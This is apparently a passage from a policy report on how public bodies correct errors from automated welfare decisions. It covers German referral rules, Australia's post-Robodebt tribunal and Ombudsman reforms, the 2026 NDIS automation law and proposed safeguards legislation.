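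German law on rehabilitation for disabled people limits both the cost and the wait when several public bodies may be responsible for the same wheelchair or retraining course. The body that receives an application has two weeks to decide whether it is responsible. If it decides it isn't, it must pass the application on, and the second body must normally deal with it even if it thinks it isn't responsible either. The bodies then settle the bill among themselves. If they give no decision and no good reason for the delay within two months, the law generally treats the application as approved.

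German benefits law also treats an application sent to the wrong office as filed on the day it arrived there. A similar rule would have preserved Ruth's appeal if she had sent her complaint to the ombudsman within the six weeks. The rule would be harder to apply to courts and prosecutors, which must stay independent and cannot take orders from an agency. But an ombudsman or data protection authority could be required to forward any complaint it lacks the power to resolve, along with the date it was first received.

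Australia has strengthened its Ombudsman since Robodebt. A 2025 act requires agency heads and their staff to help with its investigations and widens its access to records. This addresses officials' withholding of documents in 2017. The Royal Commission also found that the Ombudsman had been reluctant to use powers it already had, and the act would not have changed that reluctance. Carney considers a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng the most effective so far. Under it, a single body would hear individual cases and continuously monitor automated systems.

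### Correcting similar cases after one ruling

In 2020 a former British pensions minister, Steve Webb, drew attention to women whose state pensions were too low. The pensions department then searched its own records instead of waiting for claims. By the end of 2024 it had reviewed nearly a million records, found about 131,000 underpayments and calculated arrears of about £800 million. In 2021 auditors reported that staff were expected to cost about £24 million, or 3 pence for each pound of arrears, though the work ran late.

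Australian law does not require a search like this after a lost appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that accounted for about 96% of new tribunal cases between July 2023 and May 2024. None had a public plan for learning from the rulings, and only two had an internal plan for the whole agency. In many cases the agency sent its documents but did not appear at the hearing. The Ombudsman recommended that agencies publish a commitment to learn from the tribunal and that senior managers receive quarterly reports on rulings and settlements.

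The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, has stronger powers. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived. An agency then has three months to tell the council what it has done in response. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must consider.

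Within two months, the president used the power to refer systemic problems. The first referral concerned Centrelink's method of splitting wages between payment periods, which the old tribunal had rejected that August. But the department had already announced in October that it would recalculate the debts using its own reading of the law, and in March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry.

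The department had a reasonable argument for not applying the tribunal's ruling to everyone. A majority of federal judges later disagreed with the tribunal about how to correct the errors, and the High Court dismissed an appeal in 2026. If the law had forced the department to apply the first ruling at once, it might have had to recalculate at least 100,000 debts twice. A better rule would require an agency to stop raising and collecting the disputed debts after an authoritative ruling against it, then correct everyone's case when the appeals are over.

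Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but do too little about systemic harm. Carney reaches this view by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. People might learn that the scheme was automated but not how it worked. Some would win their appeals, and the department could no longer hide those losses, because the tribunal can publish them. But no one would have to correct the other debts.

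The process would also be slow. The target for an internal review is 49 days, and in 2023–24 the tribunal's median time for cases from Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, was 16 weeks. At Robodebt's peak rate of 20,000 new debts a week, the scheme would raise 460,000 debts in the 23 weeks before the first ruling. If the tribunal referred the problem at once and the department took its full three months to answer, the total would reach 720,000. An automatic pause after the first ruling would prevent the last 260,000 of these. The government would lose little, because the department could still raise any valid debts later.

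Even the pause comes too late for the first 460,000, so someone has to inspect the system earlier, without waiting for an appeal. The tribunal did not detect the fault in the compliance system that gives unemployed people demerit points. In 2022 parliament had let officials choose whether to cancel these people's payments, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. After the department recognised the problem, it took ten months to pause the cancellations. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the most severe penalties were about to resume. The department pointed to software changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

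### The disability insurance act and Australia's promised law

The dispute over the National Disability Insurance Scheme concerns a law that authorises more automation. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The bill let computer programs make decisions that involve discretion or judgement, such as what support a person needs. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. They wanted discretion to stay with humans unless a decision clearly benefits the person.

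Santow and Sacher's other main objection was that the bill removed the usual internal review of automated decisions. The scheme's chief executive could replace a bad decision but would choose when to do so. In their article for UTS (2026), the university where they work, they added that officials use a similar power under immigration law only in highly exceptional circumstances.

The government said it wanted to automate routine, low-value claims that meet clear criteria. In its revised explanation of the bill, which Carney quotes, it promised to preserve "the important role of a human delegate" and participants' review rights, and said that letters would tell people when a computer had made the decision. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes denials, as the bill passed, about automation and the role of the American data company Palantir. The stated aims are reasonable, and a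 machine can check a simple claim faster and more consistently than a person. But automating only routine claims did not require a clause covering discretion.

A tool that became mandatory in November 2025 decides how much aged care funding older people receive, based on answers that human assessors collect. Some people whose health had worsened were given less support after asking for a new assessment, and the assessors could not override the result. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their own judgement, and the government later allowed corrections where a result was clearly wrong.

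The general law on automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended in 2023 still does not exist. The government consulted on it in late 2024 and promised in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. Carney is not optimistic because the government has given too little detail, and he notes that the 2024 consultation paper left out monitoring and enforcement. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government had still not committed to safeguards in September.

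That month the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its main parts as openness about where agencies use automation, human control over high-risk decisions and a quick right to review. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. The register would help journalists and lawyers notice a system, and the audits could begin without a victim. But the bill has little chance unless the government supports it.

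*Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026) presents the compliance work as minimal and based on risk, which keeps costs down for agencies that automate simple tasks. Carney opposes sorting welfare systems by risk. Centrelink's method of splitting wages usually produced small errors in any one fortnight, so an agency could easily have classed it as low-risk, but the errors added up over years and affected at least 100,000 debts.
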